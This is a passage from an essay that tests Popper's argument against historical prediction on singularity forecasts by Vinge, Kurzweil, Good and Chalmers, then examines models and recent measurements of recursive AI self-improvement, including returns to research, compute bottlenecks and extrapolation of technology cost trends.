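In *Predictability and the growth of knowledge* (2004), the philosopher Eerik Lagerspetz defends Popper's argument against some of its critics. He also finds that the argument itself depends on a weak form of historicism.

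Step 1 of Popper's argument concerns the whole course of history, and it supports a conclusion about the future only if knowledge continues to influence events as strongly as it has so far. The argument also requires that knowledge keep growing. Neither assumption is a truth of logic. Scientific research could stop after a nuclear war, or a world government could freeze technology at its present level. Then new knowledge would no longer upset predictions, and some long-run forecasts might become easier. To rule these futures out, Popper would have to project a pattern from the past into the future, which is what he criticized historicists for doing.

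The projection is modest. Popper needs to expect only that people will go on learning important things, without specifying stages, dates or a final destination. He could defend it as an explained trend that depends on universities, competition between companies and curiosity. But he can no longer claim to have refuted historicism on "strictly logical" grounds, because his conclusion depends on evidence about how societies behave.

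Kurzweil can't escape Popper's argument by denying that knowledge will keep growing, because his own forecast depends on that growth. The more technology accelerates, the more unforeseen discoveries there will be before 2045, and the more chances they will have to change what happens.

### Marx, Spengler and Kurzweil

McDonough accepts that Popper's argument refutes Marx but denies that it refutes Oswald Spengler, who wrote *The Decline of the West*. Spengler thought that each culture goes through a life cycle like an organism's and that the West was nearing the end of its own. Popper disliked this theory and compared it to fortune-telling.

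Marx was an easier target because he claimed to be doing science. He compared his economic law of motion to Newton's laws, and he expected feudalism, capitalism and socialism to follow one another in a fixed order. McDonough argues that Marx could not have known how later knowledge would upset this sequence. For instance, he didn't foresee that the classes of workers and capitalists would blend as some workers came to own capital. The word "refutes" is still too strong. Popper's argument gives a reason to think Marx couldn't have been certain of a revolution, but the evidence that he was wrong is that revolutions did not occur where he expected them.

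McDonough defends Spengler by pointing out that step 1 refers to human knowledge in general, while step 2 refers only to scientific knowledge. Spengler believed in another kind of knowledge, an intuitive sense of a culture's destiny. If science changes only the surface of a culture and not its destiny, someone with this intuition could foresee that destiny without predicting future scientific knowledge.

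McDonough illustrates the idea with a woman who repeatedly ruins her relationships just before marriage. A psychiatrist helps her understand that she fears intimacy, but this knowledge does not change her behavior. A year later she is engaged again, and days before the wedding she gets on a bus and disappears for a week. In another example, a policeman doubts that a clever thirteen-year-old will keep his promise to stop stealing, and that night the boy robs a church collection box.

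These stories support the useful point that some outcomes are easier to predict because new knowledge hardly affects them. They give less support to intuition. The policeman has seen many similar boys in 35 years, so his doubt rests on ordinary experience that anyone could check against the records. Spengler had only eight great cultures to compare, and the one whose future he wanted to know had not yet ended. McDonough replies that he doesn't need to prove that intuitive knowledge exists, because Popper gave no argument against it. That is a fair point about Popper, whose step 2 covers only "rational or scientific methods". But Spengler then escapes Popper's argument by giving up any claim to evidence others could weigh. He called his discoveries "true for me", and readers who don't share his intuition have no reason to accept them.

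Kurzweil cannot avoid Popper's argument in the same way. He offers measurements, equations and dates, as Marx offered economic laws. He also predicts changes in science and technology themselves, not in any deeper level of history that science doesn't reach.

### The proposition that survives

Popper's argument shows only that if present evidence leaves several different discoveries possible, and the course of history depends on which of them people make, then nobody can now deduce how history will turn out. This is much weaker than his third step, and it does not prove that the future course of history is unpredictable. Someone can still predict an outcome that new discoveries would hardly affect, an invention that people can already describe, or the probability of an event whose date nobody can deduce. The argument also leaves open whether a forecaster can predict how fast knowledge will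 grow without predicting its content.

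## Predicting the pace of knowledge without its content

A drug company that starts a hundred research projects can estimate from earlier projects how many will succeed, even though it can't say which ones. Singularity forecasters can similarly reply to Popper that they don't need to know what scientists will discover in 2040, because they predict only how fast discoveries will come.

### Vinge's forecast without a route

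Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in *Omni* as his first published attempt at writing about the singularity. Fisher and Severini report that in this piece he held that the technical process leading to the singularity "cannot yet be predicted" but that this was "not important". He was more certain that the singularity would happen than how.

Ten years later, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) described four possible routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build a superhumanly intelligent computer, or a large network might "wake up" together with its users. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the brain. A critic had told Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been promising success within thirty years for the past thirty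 years, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge counted the number of routes as a reason for confidence. Having several routes does raise the odds, but by less when they depend on the same thing. If each of the four routes had an independent 30 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 76 percent. But Vinge says that all except the biological route depend largely on better hardware. Suppose there is an even chance that hardware improves enough, and that each of those three routes then has an independent 60 percent chance of success, but no chance otherwise. Each still has a 30 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one of the four succeeds falls to 63 percent.

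Fisher and Severini find three mechanisms in the paper:

- **Constant acceleration.** Technology keeps improving faster. Vinge's main evidence was the steady progress of computer hardware over the previous few decades.
- **An intelligence explosion.** Animals adapt only about as fast as natural selection works, while people can test ideas in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that machines able to run such tests at much higher speeds would bring a change as large as the rise of humans above other animals.
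- **Competition.** Automation is so valuable to rivals that a country which bans it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

Competition explains only why people keep trying, although these mechanisms seem to let us predict the pace of discovery without naming any particular discovery. Alchemists had a strong motive for making gold, but centuries of effort didn't produce any. The Adam Smith Institute's *Future Inventions* argues, partly against Popper, that people's wishes influence what they come to know because people direct research toward what they want. It also acknowledges that we don't know whether the inventions we wish for are possible. Vinge concluded that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", but whether it could happen depended on discoveries that nobody had made.

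Vinge at least gave dates, so his prediction can turn out to be wrong. The Bolshevik theorist Nikolai Bukharin, whom Jordan (1963) discusses in *Philosophy and Ideology*, claimed to know the direction of social change but not its speed, so no delay could refute him. Jordan also distinguishes a prediction from a lucky guess, which comes true but was not based on evidence. If a superhuman machine appears before the end of 2030, Vinge will have been right about the date, but we could credit his reasoning only if we also found that computing power had been the main obstacle.

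### Two forecasts about computing

One forecaster might predict that the price of computing will halve within N years, and another that technology will have transformed human affairs by date D.

The price forecast requires a fixed measure, such as calculations per second per dollar, and a reason to expect improvement. Smaller transistors, better chip designs, larger factories and cheaper electricity could all contribute. The forecaster doesn't have to know how much each will contribute, and anyone can check the forecast after N years.

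Such totals can be regular because many small improvements average out. Suppose improvements arrive independently, at a steady average rate. If engineers make 10,000 a year on average, the number in any particular year will typically be within about 1 percent of that. If a forecast instead depends on major discoveries that average four a decade, the number in any particular decade will typically differ from four by about two, or 50 percent. If it depends on a single discovery with an average wait of 20 years, there is a 22 percent chance that the discovery comes within five years and a 22 percent chance that it takes more than 30.

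The price forecast itself depends more on the content of future knowledge as N grows. Ten halvings make computing about a thousand times cheaper, and thirty make it about a billion times cheaper. Engineers may know how to achieve the next two or three halvings, but the later ones will probably need methods that nobody has invented.

Vinge's account of how he might be wrong shows that the transformation forecast depends from the beginning on the content of future knowledge. He imagined engineers failing to automate the complex design work that better hardware requires. Hardware would then stop improving in the early 2000s, leaving people with very powerful computers but no runaway growth in intelligence. He thought this would probably look like a golden age, though it would also be the end of progress. Until hardware stopped improving, its price would have fallen in the same way whether or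 not a singularity was coming.

The date also depends on facts about the brain. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop at which most participants expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most scientists believed, in which case the gap could be as large as a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, closing the smaller gap takes 20 years and closing the larger one takes 66. People who agree exactly about the pace of hardware could therefore disagree by 46 years about when it would match the brain. Matching the brain's intelligence would also require software.

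Even then, the effect on human affairs would depend on how people used the result. A government might keep a superhuman machine for military planning, or a company might sell access to everyone. Understanding Society (2009), a blog on the philosophy of social science, defends forecasts of limited social outcomes if they give a range of possibilities with probabilities and rest on known causes, but it calls forecasting the total state of a society "entirely indefensible". A singularity forecaster claims that the main features of society will change. This is less than a description of a whole future society, but it takes far more knowledge than a forecast of one price.

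### Technological prediction and prophecy

Popper used a typhoon to distinguish two kinds of useful prediction. A meteorologist may forecast a typhoon, which people cannot prevent but can shelter from if warned in time. This is a prophecy in Popper's sense, and like an eclipse forecast, it can be good science. An engineer may instead say that a shelter will need concrete buttresses on its north side to survive a typhoon. Popper called this a technological prediction because it tells people what they must do to get a certain result. The Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* column contrasts "if you want A, do B" with "A will happen".

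People can test a technological prediction by taking a specified action and seeing whether the predicted result follows. But they have to know what action to take, and they may not be able to learn that from science. The philosopher Miller (2023), in *Putting Science to Work*, stresses how indirectly scientific laws apply to engineering. The conservation of energy, for instance, rules out some engines but does not supply the design of a good one. Someone who knew all the physics of 1983 would still not have known how to build a superhuman mind.

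Vinge's 1983 claim was therefore not a technological prediction, since he left B out. At times he treated technology almost as if it were a typhoon. In an interview quoted in Elon University's archive of early predictions about the internet, he called human intervention "a weaker and weaker constraint" on technology. Yet in 1993 he compared the singularity to an avalanche, which small events can trigger, and he thought people were free to choose the starting conditions. That leaves room for engineering advice, though he admitted he wasn't sure what the right nudge would be.

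The philosopher Mark Silcox argues in *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* (2021) that speculation about the singularity falls between technological prediction and prophecy. The singularity would be a product of human ingenuity, like a shelter, but it would also reflect permanent limits on human reason, which people cannot engineer their way past, just as they cannot stop a typhoon.

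This describes Vinge's position well, but the forecast combines three claims that are clearer when separated. "If engineers do B, they will get a superhuman machine" is a technological prediction. "Engineers will do B by 2030" is a prophecy about what people will discover and decide. "People will never understand what the machine does" is a claim about human minds, and it is the least secure of the three because two of Vinge's four routes would improve those minds.

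Silcox also discusses fiction, including Iain M. Banks's novels, in which enormously intelligent machines run a civilization where people live comfortably, and Bruce Sterling's story "The Beautiful and the Sublime", in which people have left scientific thinking to machines and cultivate feeling instead. Silcox concludes that imagining life alongside superior minds requires even more doubt than Popper had about whether people can understand their own history. Such stories can reveal assumptions that forecasters hadn't noticed, but they are poor evidence about what superior machines would do, because human writers invented all of the fictional machines' thoughts.

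### Predicting that prediction will fail

Vinge called the singularity a point where "our models must be discarded". In a 1995 *Wired* interview, he said that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". People often predict, without contradiction, that something will be unpredictable. A dealer who shuffles a pack of cards thoroughly can predict that nobody will be able to name the top card. Meteorologists know that small errors will make their daily forecasts useless after about two weeks.

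In Vinge's case the cause would be minds smarter than ours. An ordinary chess player can't predict a champion's moves, because anyone who could would play equally well. But the player can confidently predict that the champion will win, which is a real example of predicting an outcome without its content. This works because chess has fixed rules and the champion wants to win, but nobody knows what a superhuman machine would want.

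Vinge could not consistently hold that everything after the singularity is unknowable. In his 1993 paper, he predicts that progress will become much faster and that superhuman minds will probably communicate far faster than speech allows. If nothing about that period were knowable, he would have no grounds for these claims or for saying that the human era will end. He could consistently make the weaker claim that most detailed forecasts will fail but a few general ones will hold.

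But the weaker version makes the date harder to defend. Vinge expected change to speed up before the singularity, and he thought the triggering event would probably surprise even the researchers who caused it. A forecaster's models should therefore become less reliable as the date approaches, yet someone who predicts that our models will fail in 2030 has to trust them through the late 2020s.

### Deutsch's objection

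The physicist David Deutsch, who builds on Popper's philosophy, rejects even probabilistic forecasts of civilization's future in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He distinguishes prediction, which follows from a good explanation, from prophecy, which is a claim to know what nobody can know yet. He counts forecasts of civilization's future as prophecy because it depends on ideas that people have not yet had. A player of Russian roulette can calculate the chance of survival because the gun and the rules determine it. When the astronomer Martin Rees gave civilization about an even chance of surviving the century, Deutsch objected that no comparable process determines that number.

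If he is right, predicting a 60 percent chance of a singularity by 2060 is no more justified than predicting a definite date. The objection also applies to predictions of pace, because the speed of research depends on what researchers find. A discovery may open a new field or show that an old one has little left to offer.

Deutsch goes too far if he means that nobody can put a probability on any future discovery. The drug company has records of many similar projects, so its estimates can be good even though each success consists of new knowledge. His argument is stronger for singularities because there are no earlier ones to count. A forecaster would have to break the event into parts that resemble past cases and defend how they combined those parts.

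Brett Hall, who popularizes Deutsch's work, has claimed that all predictions involving people are prophecies. Masrani replies in *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?* that we constantly make such predictions, for example that a landlord will be upset if a tenant stops paying rent. He contrasts two forecasts by Javier Milei, the economist who became president of Argentina in 2023. Milei estimated that if the government lifted its currency controls without a very strong boost to confidence, inflation would reach about 150 percent in a good case and 450 percent in a bad one. He also predicted an economic singularity, but gave no date. Masrani accepts the inflation forecast because others can check whether its condition held and whether the result followed. He places the singularity forecast among the predictions about the course of history that Popper ruled out. A date would make that forecast easier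 to check, but it would still depend on unknown discoveries.

Deutsch also denies that any mind could have ideas people could never understand. He thinks humans can in principle understand anything that can be understood, given enough time and memory, and that computers can supply the extra memory and speed. This would remove the permanent limit in Silcox's argument, but a practical limit would remain. Vinge imagines a mind that thinks a million times faster than its human masters. It would do a year's thinking in 32 seconds, so even people who could have followed every step would not have time to read its conclusions.

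### When machines make the discoveries

Popper's proof about self-prediction covers any predictor, including machine researchers. But machine researchers might make the pace of research easier to measure. A laboratory could count them, copy them and record how fast they work, which is much harder to do with human scientists. This would measure effort, though, and effort does not guarantee discoveries. More machines could search faster, but the method they are looking for may not exist.

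Pace and content are also harder to separate when research is about research itself. What biologists learn about fish this year hardly affects how fast they can study fish next year. But if machines study how to build better machine researchers, one finding can speed up all their later work. Suppose a system produces 100 results a year, and a certain discovery would double its speed. If it makes the discovery after two years, it will have 1,800 results after ten years, compared with 1,200 if the discovery takes eight years and 1,000 if the discovery is impossible.

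If a single discovery could greatly change how fast a system does research, a forecaster would need to know whether and when the system will make it to predict even the number of results. The forecaster can avoid this only by showing that research speed comes from many small improvements whose average effect is stable, so that no single discovery matters much. Records of past research can provide evidence for or against this claim about how research responds to effort.

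## Causal arguments from self-improving research

The best-known causal argument for a singularity also depends on how research responds to effort. I. J. Good gave it in a 1965 article, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", which Chalmers quotes. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that people would never need to invent anything else.

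Unlike a curve fitted to past population, this argument includes a mechanism. It also has the conditional form that Popper accepted, because it concerns what would follow if someone built an ultraintelligent machine. It therefore contains no date. Chalmers reports that Good expected such a machine by 2000, but that date doesn't follow from the argument.

### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers's three premises are that AI will reach human level, that human-level AI will lead to AI above any human, and that this will lead to AI far above any human. He supports the first partly by appeal to evolution. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. For the second, he argues that engineers will probably reach human level by an "extendible" method, meaning one that they can easily improve. For example, programmers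 can improve almost any program. Copying a human brain in software is not extendible, because improving the copy only makes it more faithful to the original brain.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh disputes this step in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), distinguishing being good at a task from being good at improving how one learns tasks. Speech recognition had become much better by then, but people had made all the improvements. Recognizing speech didn't help any system improve the learning algorithm behind it. Walsh's distinction still holds, but AI systems now do some of the work of improving learning algorithms, and the disagreement has moved to how much of it they can do.

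The step to intelligence far above human level depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is false, every machine could design a better one, as Good said, and the total improvement could still be small. Chalmers imagines a 10 percent gain followed by gains of 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on, which would compound to no more than about 21 percent over any number of generations.

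Chalmers defends the thesis with the example of Alan Turing, whose design ability he takes to be only somewhat greater than an average person's, but who designed a computer while most people designed nothing comparable. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the relationship would hold through many rounds of improvement. He also doubts that the gap in design ability was small, and notes that people more intelligent than Turing may have been much worse at designing machines. Thorstad is right that the example can't establish the premise. Chalmers himself calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle.

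Chalmers's argument requires some ability that helps create more of itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about. He doesn't need to assume that intelligence is one measurable thing. But the link might be weak, so programming ability could grow explosively while the ability to make peace or run a hospital hardly changed.

In the phrase "absent defeaters," Chalmers counts as defeaters only things that stop intelligent systems from using an ability they have. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, in a post on the technology ethics website IEET, took the term to cover anything that might get in the way. Prinz (2013) makes the better point that the likelihood of superintelligence depends on the likelihood of defeaters, which Chalmers doesn't estimate.

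Chalmers's list of defeaters includes shortages of resources, and he remarks that it won't matter much whether a shortage prevents systems from using an ability or means they never had it. Suppose machine researchers have good ideas but too few chips to test them. If the shortage is a defeater, his conclusion still holds, but we can't use it to predict what happens in a world that is short of chips. If it isn't, the proportionality thesis is false in that world. Either way, a forecaster has to find out how many chips the research needs.

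### When each doubling comes faster

A simple model shows how strong the feedback must be. Let I be all the research done on AI so far, and let A be the performance of the resulting systems, with

A = I^r

The exponent r, called the returns to research, is the number of times performance doubles each time cumulative research doubles. Suppose also that AI systems do all the research, at a rate equal to their performance A, so that systems twice as good do twice as much research per month.

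To double A, the systems must multiply I by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But each doubling also makes the systems twice as fast at research, so the next one takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long. The table assumes the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | First four doublings, in months | Time to a thousandfold gain | Long-run growth |
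|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 40 months | infinite at about 41 months |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years | exponential |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 1,023 years | ever slower |

In Sandberg's growth equation, φ = 2 − 1/r, so φ is greater than 1 exactly when r is greater than 1. When r is 0.5, φ is zero and performance rises by the same amount every year.

Good's premise is true in all three rows, because every machine designs a better one, but an explosion occurs only in the first. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point that a feedback structure "supplies no growth law by itself".

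Chalmers quotes a 1996 argument by Yudkowsky in which computing speed doubles after two years, then one year, then six months, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Doubling times can keep halving in this model only if r is infinite, which means Yudkowsky assumed that the hundredth doubling would take no more work than the first.

The formula reaches infinity only if r is above 1, but that threshold matters less for the next decade or so. A thousandfold gain takes 7.7 years if r is 1.1 and 14.5 years if r is 0.9, and either would transform the technology. Forecasters can therefore learn a lot about how capable AI will be in 15 years without knowing whether r is above 1.

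### Whether harder ideas prevent an explosion

Thorstad's best-known objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. Every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. He argues that machine researchers would face the same problem, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who is looking.

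The main evidence comes from "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), in which the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated that research productivity in the American economy halves about every 13 years. They also studied Moore's law and, as Thorstad reports, found that the research effort needed to double the capacity of chips rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

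These findings show that research gets harder, but the model already allows for that. Growth still explodes if the supply of research rises faster than the difficulty, as it does when r is 2 and each doubling takes 41 percent more research than the last.

When growth is steady, we can estimate r by dividing the number of times performance doubled by the number of times research effort doubled. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, while research effort grew eighteenfold, which is just over four doublings, so r for chips is about 5. For the whole economy, suppose technology raises output per person by 2 percent a year, which doubles it every 35 years, while research effort has to double every 13 years. Then r is about 0.4. Ideas were getting harder to find in both cases, but r was above 1 for chips and below 1 for the whole economy.

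Chip research did not run away, despite its high r, because people did most of it and their number did not rise with the number of transistors. Thorstad also questions whether more transistors bring proportionally more intelligence. The transistor count of the best chips rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, but he doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey in which Thompson and colleagues found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modeling. If a thousand times more computing makes a machine only slightly better at research, the rate of research isn't proportional to A, and a high r for chips doesn't show that research would run away.

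The ratings are weaker evidence than they look. Chess ratings are logarithmic, with a 400-point lead giving odds of about ten to one, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Walsh and Chalmers both point out that intelligence may grow exponentially on one scale and linearly on another. An argument about self-improvement doesn't have to choose a scale if it is based on how much more research gets done when a better model replaces an older one. Thorstad can fairly demand that measurement from anyone who predicts an explosion.

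He also finds a plain error in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom calculates the rate of improvement in AI by dividing the effort applied by the difficulty of improving it. He gets hyperbolic growth by supposing that systems had been doubling in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which would mean that progress was getting easier. Bloom and his colleagues found that effort had risen steeply, so Bostrom has no historical basis for assuming that difficulty was falling.

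Thorstad concludes that nobody should place much confidence in the singularity hypothesis, and even that its falsity should be uncontroversial. His arguments support the first claim better than the second. They show that Chalmers and Bostrom didn't establish how fast AI would improve, but this isn't evidence that it would improve slowly. To support the second claim, Thorstad treats the hypothesis as very unlikely from the start, because sustained explosive growth is so rare. How much that rarity should count against a direct estimate of r for AI depends on how good the estimate is.

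### Chips, experiments and training time

Even a high r would not be enough if research had to wait for something AI can't speed up. Thorstad borrows an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and his colleagues. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole becomes only ten times faster.

*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), from the research institute Forethought, is the most detailed attempt to answer this objection for AI software. Eth and Davidson consider what would happen if AI systems took over AI research while the number of chips stayed fixed. They argue from past progress in AI algorithms that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. They then examine two bottlenecks: training a new system from scratch takes months, and testing a new algorithm often takes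 a lot of computing power.

Training time matters because it sets a minimum time between generations. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes this delay in its model, along with the strength of the feedback and the rising difficulty of progress. If r is 2 and no doubling can take less than three months, the doublings take 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 and 3 months, and then stay at 3. At 41 months, when the original formula reaches infinity, performance has risen about 170-fold. It keeps growing sixteenfold a year after that but never becomes infinite.

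Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient in the past, so the same chips could run them faster and faster. If so, the minimum time they take would fall as AI improved. This reply is reasonable if developers use the efficiency gains to shorten training runs, but they could instead train larger models for just as long.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a follow-up by Davidson and Houlden, adds quantities that the simple model leaves out, including the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research and how far software can improve before it reaches its effective limits. If only a hundredfold improvement is left, growth with r at 2 stops after about 37 months. The paper also allows for diminishing returns to researchers who work in parallel, since a hundred researchers rarely do in one day what one researcher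 does in a hundred days. If doubling the machine workforce raised the rate of useful research by only 50%, r would have to exceed about 1.7, not 1, for growth to keep accelerating.

Experiments are the harder bottleneck to assess. By one estimate, 90 percent of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. A laboratory that multiplied its machine researchers by a hundred without buying more chips could work much faster if better judgment could replace most experiments. But it would hardly speed up if every idea needed a test of a fixed size, because the extra researchers would have to wait for chips.

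In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to determine which of these is closer to the truth, using changes in the relative prices of research labor and computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) describes the 2025 findings as inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments must get larger as models do. If a technique that works on a small model often fails on a large one, researchers must test at close to full scale, and those tests will need a lot of computing power even with better algorithms.

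Cunningham and colleagues cite some evidence for this from Hans Gundlach and others, who found that algorithms have improved faster for large models than for small ones. In the extreme case, improvements help only up to a limit set by the computing power used for training. A leap in algorithms would then bring a one-time gain, and further progress would have to wait for more chips. But researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected ever more chips. If the supply of chips had stayed fixed, they might have looked for different methods.

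Selling AI services could pay for the missing chips, since better models earn more money to spend on computing power. Cunningham and colleagues expect these economic loops to be slower than the one within software, and their effect on the wider economy is hard to see so far. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

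### Measuring the loop

Cunningham and colleagues also try to estimate whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. By "self-sustaining acceleration" they mean that AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. They multiply three quantities, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1:

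- The return to research, which is r. They put it at about 1, because both the efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort spent on improving them have roughly tripled each year.
- The gain in model capability from better algorithms. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. A threefold gain in efficiency adds about 7 points.
- The extra research effort that each additional point brings. They have almost no direct evidence for this.

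The product exceeds 1 if each index point raises research effort by at least 15 percent. To estimate the actual increase, the paper compares two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported working four times as fast with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded, which is well short of 15 percent.

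A product below 1 still amplifies improvements. At 9 percent a point, the product is about 0.6, so a 1 percent improvement in algorithms eventually leads to another 0.6 percent, then 0.36 percent and so on, for a total of 2.5 percent. Human effort and new chips would produce more progress than before, but progress would slow if they stopped growing.

The result is less secure than it looks from the gap between 9 and 15. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms have been improving. The table shows what each estimate would imply if research effort still tripled every year.

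| Yearly improvement in algorithms | r | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18 percent |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15 percent |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13 percent |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7 percent |

With the highest estimate, 9 percent per point would already be enough. That estimate covers the whole process of building a model, while some lower estimates cover only the first stage of training. If research effort has also grown faster recently, the true r would be lower than 2.1. Even so, reasonable values for one input put the present on either side of the threshold.

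The 9 percent figure could also be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 percent a point over the same 16 points. A speed-up on human tasks also overstates the gain in research, since research needs computing power as well as labor. But the recent rate could be higher than the average. If engineers' speed doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4, the average would still be 9 percent a point, but the gain over the last 4 would be 19 percent a point.

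Companies' own records show that the way AI researchers work has changed greatly and quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes staff writing code and documents by hand until 2023, then copying short pieces of code from chatbots, and from 2025 using agents that write whole files. Drawing on the same work, Cunningham and colleagues report that engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In tests on choices that had come up in AI research, Claude Mythos Preview beat the human researchers 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for models released in 2025.

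However, AI can take over a large share of the work without making research much faster. If it did a quarter of a laboratory's research instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.33 times as fast.

OpenAI's figures measure what the company puts into AI-assisted research. In July 2026 it said that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding assistance had grown a hundredfold in six months. A chart from an OpenAI report, reproduced on Willison's blog (2026), shows the median researcher's AI use rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. OpenAI evidently considers the help worth paying for. But if research effort is growing that fast and algorithms aren't improving as fast, the return to research must be falling.

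AI systems may also be doing the easiest part first. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples by taking the low-hanging ones. Progress may then come in spurts. Suppose two processes each use half the computing power needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the computing power needed for that process, training would become only twice as efficient. The gains may also be confined to tasks that a computer can check, such as making code run faster, and do little for open-ended research. Chalmers worried that abilities might be weakly linked in this way.

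Two of the economists considered these reasons for a slowdown in a note for METR (2026). They found none overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also explained that people disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun because they define it differently. Some writers use the term for any feedback from AI to its own development, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself without people. It is clearly happening by the broadest definition, but that does not show whether r and the other quantities are large enough for an explosion.

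Even if the technical condition is met, people might choose to stop. Chalmers thought that the most likely defeater was a lack of will or active prevention. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the American government would not block the research, because a foreign power might then develop the technology first. But opposition from local residents led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-center projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

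## Extending measured trends in technology and AI

Nobody has a good measurement of how much AI research speeds up further AI research, but the results of that research are easier to record. A forecaster can plot the cost of computing or the test scores of AI models, find the average rate of improvement and extend the line. In Popper's terms the line is a trend, not a law, so the forecast's reliability depends on how long such trends usually last and how far results deviate from them. There is good evidence about this for the cost of ordinary technologies, but AI has only a few years of data, and people disagree about what the data measure.

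### Moore's and Wright's laws

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compares six formulas for predicting cost, using yearly cost and production figures for 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminum, beer and solar power. Each series covers between 10 and 39 years. Under the general form of Moore's law tested in the paper, cost falls by the same percentage every year. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for airplanes in 1936, cost falls by the same percentage each time total production to date doubles.

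Nagy and his colleagues compared the formulas by hindcasting. They fitted each formula only to data up to some past year, forecast the later years and compared the forecasts with the actual data. This is a harder test than fitting a curve to the whole record, as most of the singularity forecasters did with population. A formula that combined Moore's and Wright's laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

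Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law just behind. The two are hard to tell apart because production of nearly every technology grew exponentially. Suppose total production doubles every five years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent. Then the cost falls by 20 percent every five years, which is a constant rate, as Moore's law predicts. But if factories stopped producing, the cost would keep falling under Moore's law and stay the same under Wright's law. The good record of Moore's law therefore doesn't show that progress continues whatever people do.

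The two laws also do not provide independent checks on each other. A later study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when one law overestimated progress, the other usually did too, by a similar amount.

Forecasts became less accurate the further ahead they reached. Using solar data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues predicted that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030, they predicted 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The top of the range is four times the bottom after 11 years and more than 27 times after 21 years.

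Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out why errors grow in this way. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by an average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks stay in the series, so a bad year is not automatically made up later. If a forecaster estimates the average change from m years of data and forecasts τ years ahead, the expected squared error is proportional to

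τ + τ²/m

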